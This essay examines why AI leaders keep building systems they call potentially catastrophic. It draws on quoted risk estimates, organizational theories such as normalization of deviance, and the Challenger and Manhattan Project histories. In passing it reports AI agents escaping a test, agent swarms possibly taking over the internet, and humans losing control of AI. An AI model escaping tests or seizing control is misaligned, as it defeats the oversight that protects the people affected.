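# Why AI companies keep building what their leaders say could be catastrophic

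## What AI leaders say about catastrophe and how their conduct might be explained

A frontier AI company trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as those behind the chatbots ChatGPT and Claude. Sam Altman runs OpenAI, Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, Demis Hassabis runs Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk's companies develop the Grok models. All four have publicly warned that AI could be catastrophic for humanity while continuing to build more capable systems.

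Some explanations of the leaders' conduct concern their own reasons, such as a belief that less careful people would build the technology anyway, or a wish for money and control. Others come from the sociology of organizations and concern how a company can drift into danger without anyone choosing it.

### The 2023 statement and the estimates since

The best-known joint warning is a 22-word sentence released on 30 May 2023 by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety. It said that "mitigating the risk of extinction from A.I. should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Roose (2023) reported in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* that more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers signed it, including Altman, Hassabis and Amodei. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, called it a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had voiced such worries only in private.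 The center kept the text short so that people who disagreed about the exact danger or the remedy could all sign. Signing therefore did not commit anyone to a probability, a date or a change in conduct. Two months earlier, more than 1,000 technologists and researchers, including Musk, had signed a call for a six-month pause in developing the largest models, but few of them worked at the leading companies.

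Several leaders have since given their probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparably bad outcome, a figure people in the field call "p(doom)". The estimates are hard to compare because each speaker has a different outcome in mind.

Amodei's estimate covers the broadest range of outcomes. In October 2023, according to quotations collected by the campaign group ControlAI, he put the chance that something goes "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" at 10 to 25 percent. In September 2025 he put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25 percent. Either phrase could include a lasting dictatorship or a man-made plague that most people survived. A year later, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026), he warned that a swarm of AI agents, programs that act on their own, might be able to take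 over the internet within six months to a year unless companies gave more time to safeguards.

Musk has put the risk from AI at between 10 and 20 percent since 2024, but the outcome he describes has changed. In October 2024, he told an investment conference in Riyadh that there was a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI "goes bad" (Fortune, 2024). In February 2025 he spoke of a 20 percent chance of "annihilation", and in March he told Senator Ted Cruz that killer robots wiping out humanity within five to ten years was "20% likely, maybe 10%". Most recently, in an interview with Chinese state television on 23 September 2026, he gave a 90 percent chance of prosperity and a 10 percent risk of being "replaced", according to the transcript that 陈 (2026) published as *央视财经专访埃隆·马斯克，完整视频来了！*. The Chinese wording does not make clear whether he meant human extinction or something milder.

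Musk's estimate of 10 to 20 percent probably does not cover loss of control itself. 赵, in *马斯克最新访谈*, reports that when the editor of *The Economist* asked him in the summer of 2026, Musk thought it unlikely that humans would still be in charge in ten years. He seems to expect people to lose control of AI and to think that the outcome will probably be good. So when Shontell (2026), in *Sam Altman addresses AI doomsday fears in new interview*, calls Amodei's 10 to 25 percent "slightly higher" than Musk's figure, the comparison means little.

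When a reporter in Washington pressed Altman on 30 July 2026 for the odds that AI wipes out humanity, he called them "very low" and declined to give even a range, according to TMZ's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Won't Put a Number on A.I. Wiping Out Humanity* (2026). Six weeks later he named two ways in which AI could go "very badly", as Scribner (2026) reported in *Sam Altman reveals the 2 AI threats that scare him most*: humans lose control of it, or it concentrates enormous power in one person, company or country. The two statements are largely compatible, because the July question was only about extinction. In October 2025 Altman had answered "Yes" when asked whether superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, was still the greatest threat to humanity's existence. A person can think an outcome improbable and still rank it above every other danger.

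Hassabis also seems never to have given a number. ControlAI quotes none from him, and since the group collects alarming quotations, it would be unlikely to omit one. He signed the 2023 statement, and in October 2023 he compared the risks of AI with climate change. In February 2025 he said that it "seems insane" to him to think there is nothing to worry about. His superior at Google, Sundar Pichai, called the underlying risk "actually pretty high" in June 2025, but was optimistic because he thought people would unite against the danger if it grew large enough.

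Meanwhile, the companies keep building. Musk was raising billions of dollars for his AI company xAI when he gave the Riyadh estimate. In the Chinese interview, he said his developers release a new model every month or two and should catch up with the leading companies in 2027. Amodei and Altman both called for a slower pace in September 2026, and Altman wrote that development "should be slower than it otherwise could be". By November, a group had concluded that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as quickly as the year before, according to ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026).

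### Whether the warnings are marketing

Critics have long suspected that AI leaders' warnings of catastrophe are a kind of advertising. If they are right, the leaders' conduct is much less puzzling, because the leaders do not really think they are building anything so dangerous.

There are some grounds for suspecting that AI leaders' warnings serve their companies' interests. Anyone who warns that a product might overpower humanity is also claiming that it is extraordinarily powerful, which may appeal to investors. Warnings can also help companies politically. In 2023 Altman supported rules that would require developers of the largest models to register for a government license, which an established company can do more easily than a newcomer. Some warnings have also come at convenient times. In September 2026 an Anthropic research leader publicly put the chance of human extinction within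 a decade above 10 percent. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reports that many people took this for either a blunder or "fear marketing", since it came weeks before a share offering that could value the company at $2 trillion. Altman himself mentioned catastrophe and business together in 2015, when he said that AI would most likely lead to the end of the world, "but in the meantime there ...".

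The best evidence against the suspicion that AI leaders invented the danger to promote their products is how early they began to warn of it. In June 2011 Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, put the chance of extinction within a year or so of human-level AI at "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%". Musk guessed in October 2014 that AI was the biggest threat to human existence. Altman wrote much the same in February 2015, before he co-founded OpenAI, and Amodei said in 2017, years before Anthropic existed, that he saw no reason in principle why an AI could not destroy humanity. None of the four had a chatbot to sell at the time. The fear itself is older than the industry, since the mathematician Alan Turing predicted in 1951 that machines would eventually take control. This history makes the suspicion very hard to sustain, but it does not show that the founders had nothing to gain, because a laboratory without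 products still needs investors and recruits, and a frightening prospect can attract both.

Some people have made sacrifices to warn about AI. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Turing Award for his work on neural networks, left Google in May 2023 so that he could speak more freely about the dangers. But he did not run an AI company, so his sincerity is only indirect evidence about those who do. The chief executives' sacrifices are smaller and harder to interpret. Altman told Shontell in September 2026 that an OpenAI share offering would be "ill-timed" given the safety concerns and would not take place before 2027. Delaying the offering is a real sacrifice if safety is the reason for it. He also said he would stand up to his investors if he had to pause development, but that promise requires no sacrifice until he acts on it. Amodei's charge in CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* that "For too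 long the industry lied" about the risks is hard to explain as an attempt to sell shares in an AI company.

The warnings also vary too much between leaders to be a sales campaign. Meta was competing in AI in 2023, yet Yann LeCun, who led its research, had not signed the extinction statement when it came out. In July 2026, Altman had as much to gain as anyone from public awe at AI, yet he told a reporter that the odds of catastrophe were very low. It seems most likely that leaders sincerely believe the core of the warnings and that companies have some choice about when and how strongly to voice them. A leader who believes the warnings and finds them useful still has to explain why he keeps building AI.

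### Six explanations

Normalization of deviance is a group's gradual acceptance of departures from its own safety standard because no disaster has followed. The sociologist Diane Vaughan developed the idea to explain why NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. For example, an AI company might have a rule that it finishes every safety test before releasing a model. Then a rival announces a launch, the company releases its own model with some tests still running, and nothing bad happens. Next time, the staff cite that release as evidence that the shorter testing is enough, and after a few rounds it becomes the rule, without anyone having lied or felt reckless. The process usually starts with production pressure, which comes from schedules, money or rivals and makes safety work look like delay. The idea explains particular decisions better than it explains the whole enterprise, since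 a chief executive who tells reporters that there is a 25 percent chance of disaster clearly still sees the danger.

Structural secrecy occurs when division of labor, hierarchy and specialization keep safety information from decision-makers without anyone intending to hide it. For example, a tester might find a worrying behavior in a model and write twenty pages about it. Her manager condenses them to a paragraph, and the executive who approves the release sees a green mark in a spreadsheet. In a cover-up, by contrast, someone knows that the information matters and withholds it on purpose. The leaders of AI companies clearly know that AI may be dangerous, but they could still be unaware that a particular model failed a particular test.

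Decoupling is a gap between what an organization says and what it does or achieves. In policy-practice decoupling, staff do not follow the formal policy. In means-ends decoupling, they follow it faithfully, but doing so does little to achieve its goal. The most likely place to look for either in the AI industry is a company's safety framework, its published policy on which model capabilities require which safeguards. For example, a company might skip an evaluation that its framework requires, or it might run every evaluation on time but learn very little about whether anyone could control the model.

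The strategic argument, "better us than them", is that a careful developer reduces total risk by staying at the frontier, because others would build the technology anyway. Let *p* be the probability of catastrophe with the careful company at the frontier, and *q* the probability without it. The absolute risk is *p*. The marginal risk, which is what the company adds, is *p* − *q*, and the argument needs only that this be negative. A leader can therefore put the risk at 25 percent and keep building without contradicting himself. If the risk without his company would be 30 percent, his work lowers it by five points. But if the company's entry has sped up the race, and the risk without it would be only 20 percent, his work raises it by five points, however careful the staff are. Nobody can observe *q*, and the people who estimate it have a stake in the answer. According to 赵, Musk gave *The Economist*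 a version of the argument, saying that he could not stop AI even if he wanted to, so it is better to be inside and influence its direction.

The self-interest explanation is that leaders keep building AI for money, status or control, whatever reasons they give. They need not be lying. People easily believe arguments that favor what they already want, and "better us than them" favors anyone who wants to run the world's leading AI company. Altman says he fears that one person or company could use AI to dominate everyone else, and a leader with that fear has a motive to make sure that company is not a rival. However, self-interest can explain almost any behavior after the fact, because even caution that hurts the company may be an investment in reputation. The explanation is therefore worth testing only where safety and self-interest clearly conflict.

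Finally, leaders may judge that the benefits justify the risk. The editor of *The Economist* asked Musk whether he would board a rocket that had a 10 to 20 percent chance of exploding and killing him. He said yes, and added that all anyone can do is make the bad outcome less likely. He expects AI to bring material abundance by about 2036. In a simple expected-value calculation, someone who puts the risk at 10 percent should go ahead if the loss would be less than nine times as large as the gain. The size of the loss depends on how one values extinction, which would also remove every later generation. The calculation also leaves out the option of building the same technology more slowly. If ten more years of safety research would halve the risk, the added danger of building now should be weighed only against what people would lose by waiting. Musk's rocket passenger also consents to the risk,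 which most people exposed to the risk from AI have not done.

These explanations lead to different expectations about what the record should contain.

| Explanation | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Normalization of deviance | Insiders stop seeing the departure from the standard as a departure | Insiders name the departure at the time and leaders proceed anyway |
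| Structural secrecy | Those who decide lack facts that others in the organization hold | The facts reached the deciders before the decision |
| Decoupling | Safety policies leave budgets and release dates as they were | A policy delays a release or moves money against commercial interest |
| Strategic argument | A company's conduct changes when its rivals' conduct does | Rivals slow down verifiably and the company does not |
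| Self-interest | Conduct follows money and control when these conflict with safety | Leaders give up large gains for safety with no visible return |
| Benefits justify the risk | Leaders would continue even without rivals | Leaders stop or slow down once nobody is racing them |

More than one of these explanations can be true of the same company, at different levels. A chief executive may continue because of the strategic argument, while a release manager has come to regard a shortened test as normal and the board relies on a safety framework that has never delayed a launch. One explanation can also contribute to another. A leader who thinks his company must stay at the frontier for safety's sake has to match his rivals' release dates, and under that pressure engineers come to accept less testing. Normalization among engineers is therefore not evidence that the chief executive's stated reasons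 are false. How leaders act when a rival slows down, or when caution becomes expensive, is better evidence of their reasons.

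## The Challenger launch: how NASA came to accept a known fault

Diane Vaughan developed her theory of normalization of deviance by studying the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Hot gas had burned through a joint in one of the shuttle's two boosters, the solid-fuel rockets that helped lift it off the ground. NASA and Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had known for more than eight years that the joint did not behave as its designers intended.

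### From no damage to acceptable damage

Thiokol made each booster from stacked steel cases, with two rubber O-rings sealing each joint. The primary ring had to hold the gas in, and the secondary ring was its backup. Putty in the joint shielded both rings from the heat. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, led by former attorney general William Rogers, traced the history of the fault in *An Accident Rooted in History* (1986). Neither NASA nor Thiokol originally expected hot gas to touch the rings, much less burn them. NASA's rules also required almost every system on the shuttle to be "fail-safe", so that the crew could still come home after a single failure.

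In a 1977 test, engineers used water to pressurize a booster case to about one and a half times the pressure of a burning motor. They expected the pressure to close the joint, but it opened, which could leave the secondary ring with nothing to press against. Thiokol's engineers did not think this would cause significant problems. Engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, disagreed. One of them, Leon Ray, wrote that leaving the design unchanged was "unacceptable", and his branch chief sent two more memos in 1978 and 1979. NASA later adopted larger rings and thicker shims to tighten the fit but kept the basic design.

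The shuttle first flew in April 1981. After its second flight, that November, engineers found that gas had burned 0.053 inches into a primary ring. Managers did not mention this at the top-level review before the next flight.

In December 1982, after further tests, Marshall's managers accepted that the secondary ring might not seal once the joint had opened. They reclassified the joint as "Criticality 1", meaning a part with no backup whose failure could destroy the shuttle. The joint therefore no longer met the fail-safe rule, and NASA waived it in March 1983, about a week before the next launch. Many managers still considered the secondary ring a working backup in all but the worst cases.

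By the time gas burned two more rings in February 1984, Thiokol had calculated that a jet of gas could burn a ring no deeper than 0.090 inches. In the laboratory, a ring with 0.095 inches cut away had still held its pressure. NASA approved the next flight on the basis of that margin of about 5 percent. The design had allowed for no damage, but from then on managers treated any burn below a set limit as safe.

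One of NASA's safety checks was making the damage more common. Before each flight, technicians blew air into the joints to check that the rings sealed. The air left holes in the putty, and hot gas could later reach the rings through them. In the first nine flights, engineers found only one damaged ring in the joints between cases. After NASA raised the air pressure in early 1984, more than half of all flights had damage there. Engineers at both organizations knew this and accepted it because the higher pressure tested the seal better.

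The damage got worse in 1985. In January the shuttle launched with its O-rings at 53 degrees Fahrenheit, the coldest so far, and soot blew past the primary rings in two of the joints between cases. Thiokol told Marshall that the cold had made this more likely and that the condition was "not desirable but is acceptable". After an April flight, engineers found that a primary ring in a nozzle joint had never sealed. Gas had burned 0.171 inches into it, more than twice the maximum that Thiokol's latest model predicted, and had begun to burn the secondary ring. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, issued a "launch constraint", a formal notice that the problem had to be dealt with before any flight, but then waived it six times in a row.

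By then some of Thiokol's engineers were frightened. Roger Boisjoly warned in July 1985 that the same failure in a joint between cases could cause "a catastrophe of the highest order". But at a briefing in August, program managers told NASA headquarters that it was safe to keep flying while engineers looked for a solution. In October Robert Ebeling began a report on the repair team's slow progress with the word "HELP!" In December Brian Russell, a Thiokol manager, wrote a memo in favor of closing the problem in the tracking system, although nobody had fixed it. Four days later a colleague sent Marshall a request to close it. When the Commission asked Russell why he had written the memo, he answered, "Because I was asked to do it." Five days before Challenger's launch, Marshall's staff marked the problem as closed, which Mulloy later called an error.

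### The night before the launch

On 27 January 1986, forecasters expected about 26 degrees at launch time the next morning. Thiokol's engineers knew that cold rubber springs back slowly. In a bench test the previous year, a ring at 75 degrees had lost contact with the metal for 2.4 seconds, and a ring at 50 degrees had not regained it after ten minutes. That evening, engineers and managers in Utah, Alabama and Florida discussed the forecast by telephone. The Commission's *The Contributing Cause of The Accident* reconstructs the call from testimony. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, recommended that NASA not launch with the rings below 53 degrees, the coldest they had been on any earlier launch.

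George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation, but that he would not launch against Thiokol's advice. Mulloy objected that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights without it. Under that rule, he said, NASA might have to wait until April. Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about half an hour. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, went through their evidence again and stopped when they saw they were not persuading the managers. Jerry Mason, the senior Thiokol executive present, then told Lund to "take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat". Four managers agreed among themselves to recommend the launch.

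Lund later tried to explain why he had changed his mind. In every earlier review, Thiokol had needed to show that the boosters were ready to fly. That night, he said, the engineers found themselves trying to prove that the boosters would fail, and they could not.

They might have come closer with data they already had. During the call, someone pointed out that gas had also leaked past a ring on a 75-degree day, so temperature did not seem to matter. But the managers were comparing only the flights with damage, and nobody at NASA or Thiokol had compared damage with temperature across all the earlier flights. The joints between cases had been damaged on all four launches at 63 degrees or below, but on only three of the 20 at 66 degrees or above. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones was about 1 in 300.

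Challenger lifted off the next morning with its joints at about 31 degrees. The two senior officials who ran the shuttle program and the launch director all later testified that they had not known of Thiokol's objections.

### Why 24 successes proved little

The 24 successful flights that Mulloy cited were too few to reveal much about a rare failure. If each flight fails with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that *n* flights in a row succeed is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If the true failure rate was 1 in 25, the chance of 24 straight successes was 0.96²⁴, or about 38 percent, so NASA could easily have had the same record with a shuttle that dangerous. At 95 percent confidence, the record ruled out only failure rates above about 12 percent, the value of *p* for which (1 − *p*)²⁴ equals 0.05.

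The rate of 1 in 25 is realistic. The physicist Richard Feynman sat on the Commission and wrote *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to its report. He cites a safety officer's count of nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights, of which 121, or about 1 in 25, had failed. He thought 1 in 50 was fairer for a mature rocket, but a shuttle had two boosters, so the risk per flight was again about 1 in 25. He thought the rate for a single rocket might fall below 1 in 100 with special care.

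Feynman also found that people at NASA disagreed about the danger. Working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle on a given flight at roughly 1 in 100, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. Feynman pointed out that the managers' figure meant NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. The flight record could hardly settle the disagreement, because 24 straight successes had a 79 percent chance of happening under the engineers' estimate and were almost certain under the managers'. NASA would have needed about 300,000 flights without a loss to establish the managers' figure from successes alone at 95 percent confidence. The shuttle program eventually flew 135 missions and lost two shuttles, or about 1 in 68.

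These calculations make the record look better than it was, because they count every flight that came home as an unqualified success. Engineers had found burned rings after many of those flights. NASA officials were reassured that gas had burned only a third of the way to the depth at which a ring failed, and they called this a safety factor of three. Feynman compared this to a bridge whose beam cracks a third of the way through under a normal load. Nobody would say that the bridge had a safety factor of three, because its designers did not intend the beam to crack at all. He also compared the repeated launches to Russian roulette, in which surviving the first shot is no reason to feel safer about the next.

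### Vaughan's explanation

Many people who followed the Commission's hearings concluded that NASA's managers had knowingly risked the crew's lives to keep to a schedule. Sociologists call this the "amoral calculator" account, in which executives break a safety rule when they expect to gain more than they might lose. In *Theorizing disaster*, Vaughan (2004) recalls starting from the same view. She wanted an example of misconduct by an organization that did not seek profit, and Challenger seemed ideal.

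More than a year into her research, Vaughan examined the three most controversial rule violations and found that in each case the managers had followed NASA's rules. At NASA, a waiver was a signed record that engineers had given a problem extra review and could justify an exception, but the Commission's members had taken Mulloy's waivers to mean that he ignored the launch constraint. NASA also required engineers to state whether the risks that remained after all their precautions were acceptable, so the phrase "acceptable risk", which had astonished Feynman in the booster paperwork, also appeared in the paperwork for other parts of the shuttle. Vaughan concluded that the launch was a mistake and not misconduct. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), she explained it by three processes that worked together.

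Vaughan uses "the production of culture" to mean the way the engineers and managers who worked on the boosters came to share a belief that the joint was safe. Whenever they found damage, they treated it as a sign of possible danger, analyzed it, and concluded that the risk was acceptable. After a successful flight, that conclusion became a precedent. The engineers who opposed the Challenger launch had written many of the earlier analyses themselves. Vaughan rejects the comparison with Russian roulette because these people had calculations and tests to support them. But Feynman largely objected that the calculations were poor, since the formula for erosion came from fitting a curve to scattered data, and actual burns could easily be twice as deep as it predicted. He and Vaughan can both be right, because people can sincerely trust a bad model.

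The group kept reaching the same conclusion because of pressures that Vaughan calls "the culture of production." The White House and Congress had cut the shuttle's budget, and NASA's leaders promised frequent, economical flights to secure funding. Engineers were used to this pressure and saw compromise between safety, cost and schedule as a normal part of the job. One booster manager told Vaughan that he had spent far more time on parachutes than on O-rings. If a parachute failed, an expensive booster sank in the ocean, but a burned ring had no serious economic consequences.

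Structural secrecy explains why nobody outside the group stopped them. Before each flight, engineers at the lowest level of review argued all day over thick packages of charts. By the top level, the discussion had shrunk to two pages and ten minutes. After the cold flight of January 1985, an 18-page analysis that listed low temperature as a concern became a single page that did not mention temperature. NASA's safety officials could not correct this, because they depended on the same engineers to tell them which problems were serious. Everyone involved with the boosters knew about the burned rings, but doubts about what the burns meant rarely reached anyone else.

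Vaughan's account fits the years from 1981 to 1985 very well. Its weakest part is structural secrecy, at least as an explanation of what headquarters did. The Commission found that the August 1985 briefing contained enough detail for headquarters to require a repair before the next flight. Officials had many of the important facts, and they seem to have let the flights continue more because they shared the belief that the joint was safe than because they lacked information.

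### Whether the managers knowingly overrode a warning

Some of the people who tried to stop the launch remembered it differently. When Vaughan sent her manuscript to the people she had interviewed, Boisjoly was the only one who rejected her interpretation. "You make us sound like puppets," he told her. He had warned his managers plainly, and in his view they chose to go ahead. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, also argued for a delay that night. He told NASA's managers that if anything went wrong, he would not want to explain the decision to a board of inquiry. The Commission similarly concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed themselves "to accommodate a major customer".

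Vaughan replies, in part, that the Commission heard public testimony only from the seven of the 15 working engineers on the call who had opposed the launch. This made the division between engineers and managers look clearer than it was. Boisjoly testified that nobody in the Utah room had spoken in favor of launching, though he acknowledged that some colleagues had since said they would support the decision. He had also accepted the earlier flights himself. He told the Commission that in normal conditions his "comfort basis of continuing to fly" had been tests suggesting that the secondary ring would seal in the first fraction of a second. He could not quantify the danger from cold when Marshall's managers asked him to.

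The reply works against the strongest version of the charge, that the managers expected a disaster and launched anyway. They had nothing to gain from a disaster, which would hurt the schedule far more than a delay. The reply is weaker against a more modest version. The company that built the boosters clearly recommended not launching, and the managers argued until it withdrew the recommendation. Nobody would have made that recommendation if everyone had come to accept the fault as normal.

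Vaughan can explain why the engineers' evidence seemed weak to the managers, who were judging it by standards that years of damaged flights had already lowered. Those lowered standards do not fully explain why Thiokol's engineers suddenly had to prove that the boosters would fail. The wishes of an important customer probably had a lot to do with that. Boisjoly's testimony also gives some support to Vaughan, who describes a deference to hierarchy. He said he would never take away management's right to decide after hearing from an engineer, so he did nothing more once he had spoken.

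### Columbia as a test of the theory

Vaughan ended her book by warning that she expected NASA to have another accident. It had replaced many of its managers after Challenger, but the new ones worked under the same pressures. On 1 February 2003, the shuttle Columbia disintegrated as it returned to Earth because a piece of insulating foam had broken off during launch and damaged its wing.

The prediction alone is fairly weak evidence. NASA flew the shuttle 40 times between the book's publication and the loss of Columbia. At the engineers' rate of 1 in 100, the chance of losing at least one shuttle over those flights was about one in three, even if Vaughan was wrong about the causes. The history of the foam is better evidence. Pieces had struck the shuttle on many earlier flights, and the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found a "pattern of acceptance" at NASA, in which people tolerated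 the strikes without sufficient engineering justification. The O-rings had a closely similar history, in a different part of the shuttle and mostly under different managers.

But the board was not a fully independent judge of Vaughan's theory. According to *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight*, she largely wrote the chapter of its report that compares the two accidents. The interpretation of the foam evidence therefore depends partly on her, though the evidence itself does not. Both accidents also happened at NASA, so they cannot show how common the process is elsewhere.

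### Applying the theory to AI companies

Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues applied the theory to frontier AI companies in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (September 2026). They argue that four mechanisms are now at work in the industry: production pressure, false assurance from past success, structural secrecy, and the erosion of independent oversight. They illustrate these mechanisms with Challenger, the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, and the two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX airliner in 2018 and 2019. Boeing's own employees, for example, did much of the airliner's safety certification on behalf of the regulator. AI companies similarly write and enforce the policies meant to restrain them.

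They have no new data from inside an AI company, so their evidence about AI comes from published research and public events, such as the resignations of safety researchers and OpenAI's report on the escape of its agents from a test in July 2026. They chose the three disasters because investigators had documented them thoroughly, and they acknowledge that such cases can show how the mechanisms work but not how often they lead to failure. Many companies probably have tight schedules, long hierarchies and friendly regulators without ever having a disaster, and a study of disasters alone leaves them out.

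Barkett and colleagues cite a 2023 review by Nejc Sedlar and others of 33 studies in oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and rail. They report that it found consistent evidence of these dynamics in every industry it covered, so the process is probably not unique to NASA. But the review collected studies that had applied the idea of normalized deviance, and researchers tend to apply an idea where they expect it to fit, so the review is also weak evidence of how common the process is.

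Barkett and colleagues concede that the public record on AI is also consistent with companies learning from experience, and they suggest looking at when companies revise their safety frameworks. Revisions that follow new information about safety would suggest learning, while revisions that follow competitive events, such as a rival's release, would suggest that the company is normalizing deviance. This test is useful, but it does not isolate normalization. A leader who believes the strategic argument, or who simply wants the money, might also loosen a rule after a rival's release while fully aware of the danger. To show normalization, one would also need evidence that the people involved had stopped seeing the looser rule as a compromise.

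Vaughan's theory is hard to apply to AI mainly because NASA's managers thought the launch was safe, whereas Amodei and Musk openly warn of catastrophe. Small departures from safety procedures, such as shortened tests, could still become normal among the staff who release models. Outsiders can look for this by comparing the companies' public safety frameworks with what the companies do.

A company's leaders could also get used to a higher risk without lowering their estimate of it. Something similar happened at NASA with the word "catastrophe", which was an official category covering more than 700 shuttle parts. Vaughan found that people had used the word so routinely that Boisjoly's memo, which contained it, did not strike his colleagues as a strong warning. When they were really worried, they talked about having "a bad day". People who hear of a 25 percent chance of disaster at work every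 week might similarly stop being alarmed by it.

But people can only drift from a limit they once held, and an estimate of risk is not a limit. The shuttle's engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100, for crews who had agreed to fly. Amodei's estimate of 25 percent is 25 times as high, and the risk applies to everyone. Normalization may explain why an AI leader accepts a 25 percent risk of catastrophe if he once thought 1 percent was the most a company could justify and raised his limit because nothing had gone wrong so far. But a leader who was willing to accept 25 percent from the beginning must have had some other reason to start building AI.

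## The Manhattan Project: continuing with the stakes in view

Three years before the first atomic bomb test, the physicists designing the bomb asked whether it might kill everyone on Earth. They worked for the Manhattan Project, the secret American program that, with British help, built the bombs the United States dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945. Unlike NASA's managers, who thought their shuttle was safe, these physicists had discussed a global catastrophe and kept working. Some founders of AI companies have compared their work to the project.

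### Whether a bomb could ignite the air

In July 1942, Robert Oppenheimer, who later directed the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, met a small group of physicists in Berkeley. The group included Edward Teller, Hans Bethe and Emil Konopinski, according to *The earliest DT nuclear fusion discoveries* (2023). An atomic bomb releases energy by fission, the splitting of heavy nuclei. Teller hoped to use the bomb's heat to start fusion, in which light nuclei join and release energy. He then wondered whether the heat might also fuse nitrogen nuclei in the air. If each fusion heated the air enough to cause more, the reaction could spread through the whole atmosphere.

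Oppenheimer told his superior, Arthur Compton, who was on vacation in Michigan, that an atomic explosion might ignite the air. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) recounts that Compton later called this "the ultimate catastrophe" and wrote that it would be "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk it. The two men decided to keep working while others studied the danger. Their work did not yet put anyone at risk of this, because only an explosion could cause the fire.

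Bethe, an authority on fusion in stars, soon found that the reaction was "incredibly unlikely". In a 1991 interview that Horgan (2023) published in *Oppenheimer, Bethe and the Doomsday Hypothesis*, Bethe said he had quickly convinced Teller of this.

The best-known figure for the risk of destroying the Earth comes from a 1959 magazine article by the novelist Pearl Buck. According to Buck, Compton said he would have stopped the project if the chance was more than about three in a million, and the calculated chance was slightly less. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* reprints the passage.

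The number is poor evidence of what the physicists calculated, though Compton may well have had some such limit in mind. Bethe thought Buck had misunderstood Compton. He insisted that ignition was impossible and that nobody had ever calculated such a probability, and he recalled that Compton never saw the calculations. Philip Ball points out in Nautilus that many of Compton's quotations in the article repeat his 1956 memoir almost word for word, so it is unclear how much of the interview took place.

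But Bethe may have remembered the episode as simpler than it was. Soon after the war, he told a Senate committee only that ignition "seems extremely unlikely", according to Time. In a comment that Horgan published, the historian Alex Wellerstein suspects that Bethe had grown tired of the question by 1991 and was playing down the concerns of 1945.

Konopinski, Teller and Cloyd Marvin set out the full argument in a technical report, LA-602, in August 1946, a year after the first test. Fusing nitrogen would heat the air, but the hot electrons in it would also radiate energy away. The reaction could spread only if the air gained energy faster than it lost it. The three physicists assumed that nitrogen fuses much more easily than they thought likely. Even so, the losses were greater than the gains at every temperature. They came closest at roughly 100 billion degrees, where the losses were still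 1.6 times the gains, and no bomb anyone was considering could heat enough air to that temperature. The physicists still asked for further work, because the argument was complex and had little experimental support.

Physicists have since checked the result at least twice. A group under Gregory Breit reached essentially the same conclusion in 1951, before the first test of a hydrogen bomb. In the 1970s, scientists at the Livermore laboratory calculated that a bomb could ignite the oceans only if they contained 20 times as much heavy hydrogen as they do and the bomb were about 400,000 times as powerful as the largest ever exploded.

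### What the calculation settled

Ord credits the physicists with taking Teller's worry seriously, but he criticizes how they checked it. Wartime secrecy kept outside experts from reviewing the work, and the people doing it wanted their country to have the bomb. He also points out that the same community later made a serious mistake. In 1954, scientists at Los Alamos expected the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb to release the energy of five million tons of TNT. It released three times as much because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the fuel would contribute nothing.

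When the possible loss is this large, a small chance of a mistake can matter more than the calculated risk. Suppose a calculation shows no danger, but there is a 1 percent chance that it contains a serious error. If an error would mean a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster, the true risk is 0.01 × 0.001, or 10 in a million. That is more than three times the limit Buck attributed to Compton.

The comparison with Castle Bravo somewhat understates the strength of the ignition argument. The lithium assumption made the bomb look weaker than it was, whereas the assumptions in LA-602 made ignition look easier than it was, so a dangerous error was probably less likely in the ignition work. Ord's remedy, having a second team analyze the problem independently, would still have taken little effort compared with what was at stake.

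Nobody can do a similar calculation for AI. Before the test, physicists could estimate the properties of nuclei that determine whether air can burn in this way. But whether people lose control of an AI system depends on how it behaves in situations nobody has tried and on what companies and governments do with it, and no known equation covers all of this. The probabilities that AI leaders give are therefore personal judgments. They are also far higher than the limit Buck reported. Amodei's 25 percent is more than 80,000 times that limit, though it includes outcomes less terrible than the end of life on Earth.

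The Manhattan Project also created the danger of a nuclear arms race, which nobody could calculate. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr warned colleagues at Los Alamos about this in 1944. He hoped to prevent it by bringing the Soviet Union into the project as a partner, but Winston Churchill blocked the plan. Before the physicists tested a bomb, they had resolved, as far as they could, whether it could ignite the atmosphere, but they finished it without a comparable answer to Bohr's warning.

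### The race against Germany

Many of the scientists joined because they feared that Germany would get the bomb first. German chemists had discovered fission in December 1938, and by April 1939 the German military had a secret nuclear project. In a memorandum that launched the British program, the refugee physicists Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls wrote that no shelter would protect people against such a weapon. They thought the best reply to a German bomb was the threat of another, so they wanted production to start quickly, even if Britain never intended to attack with the bomb.

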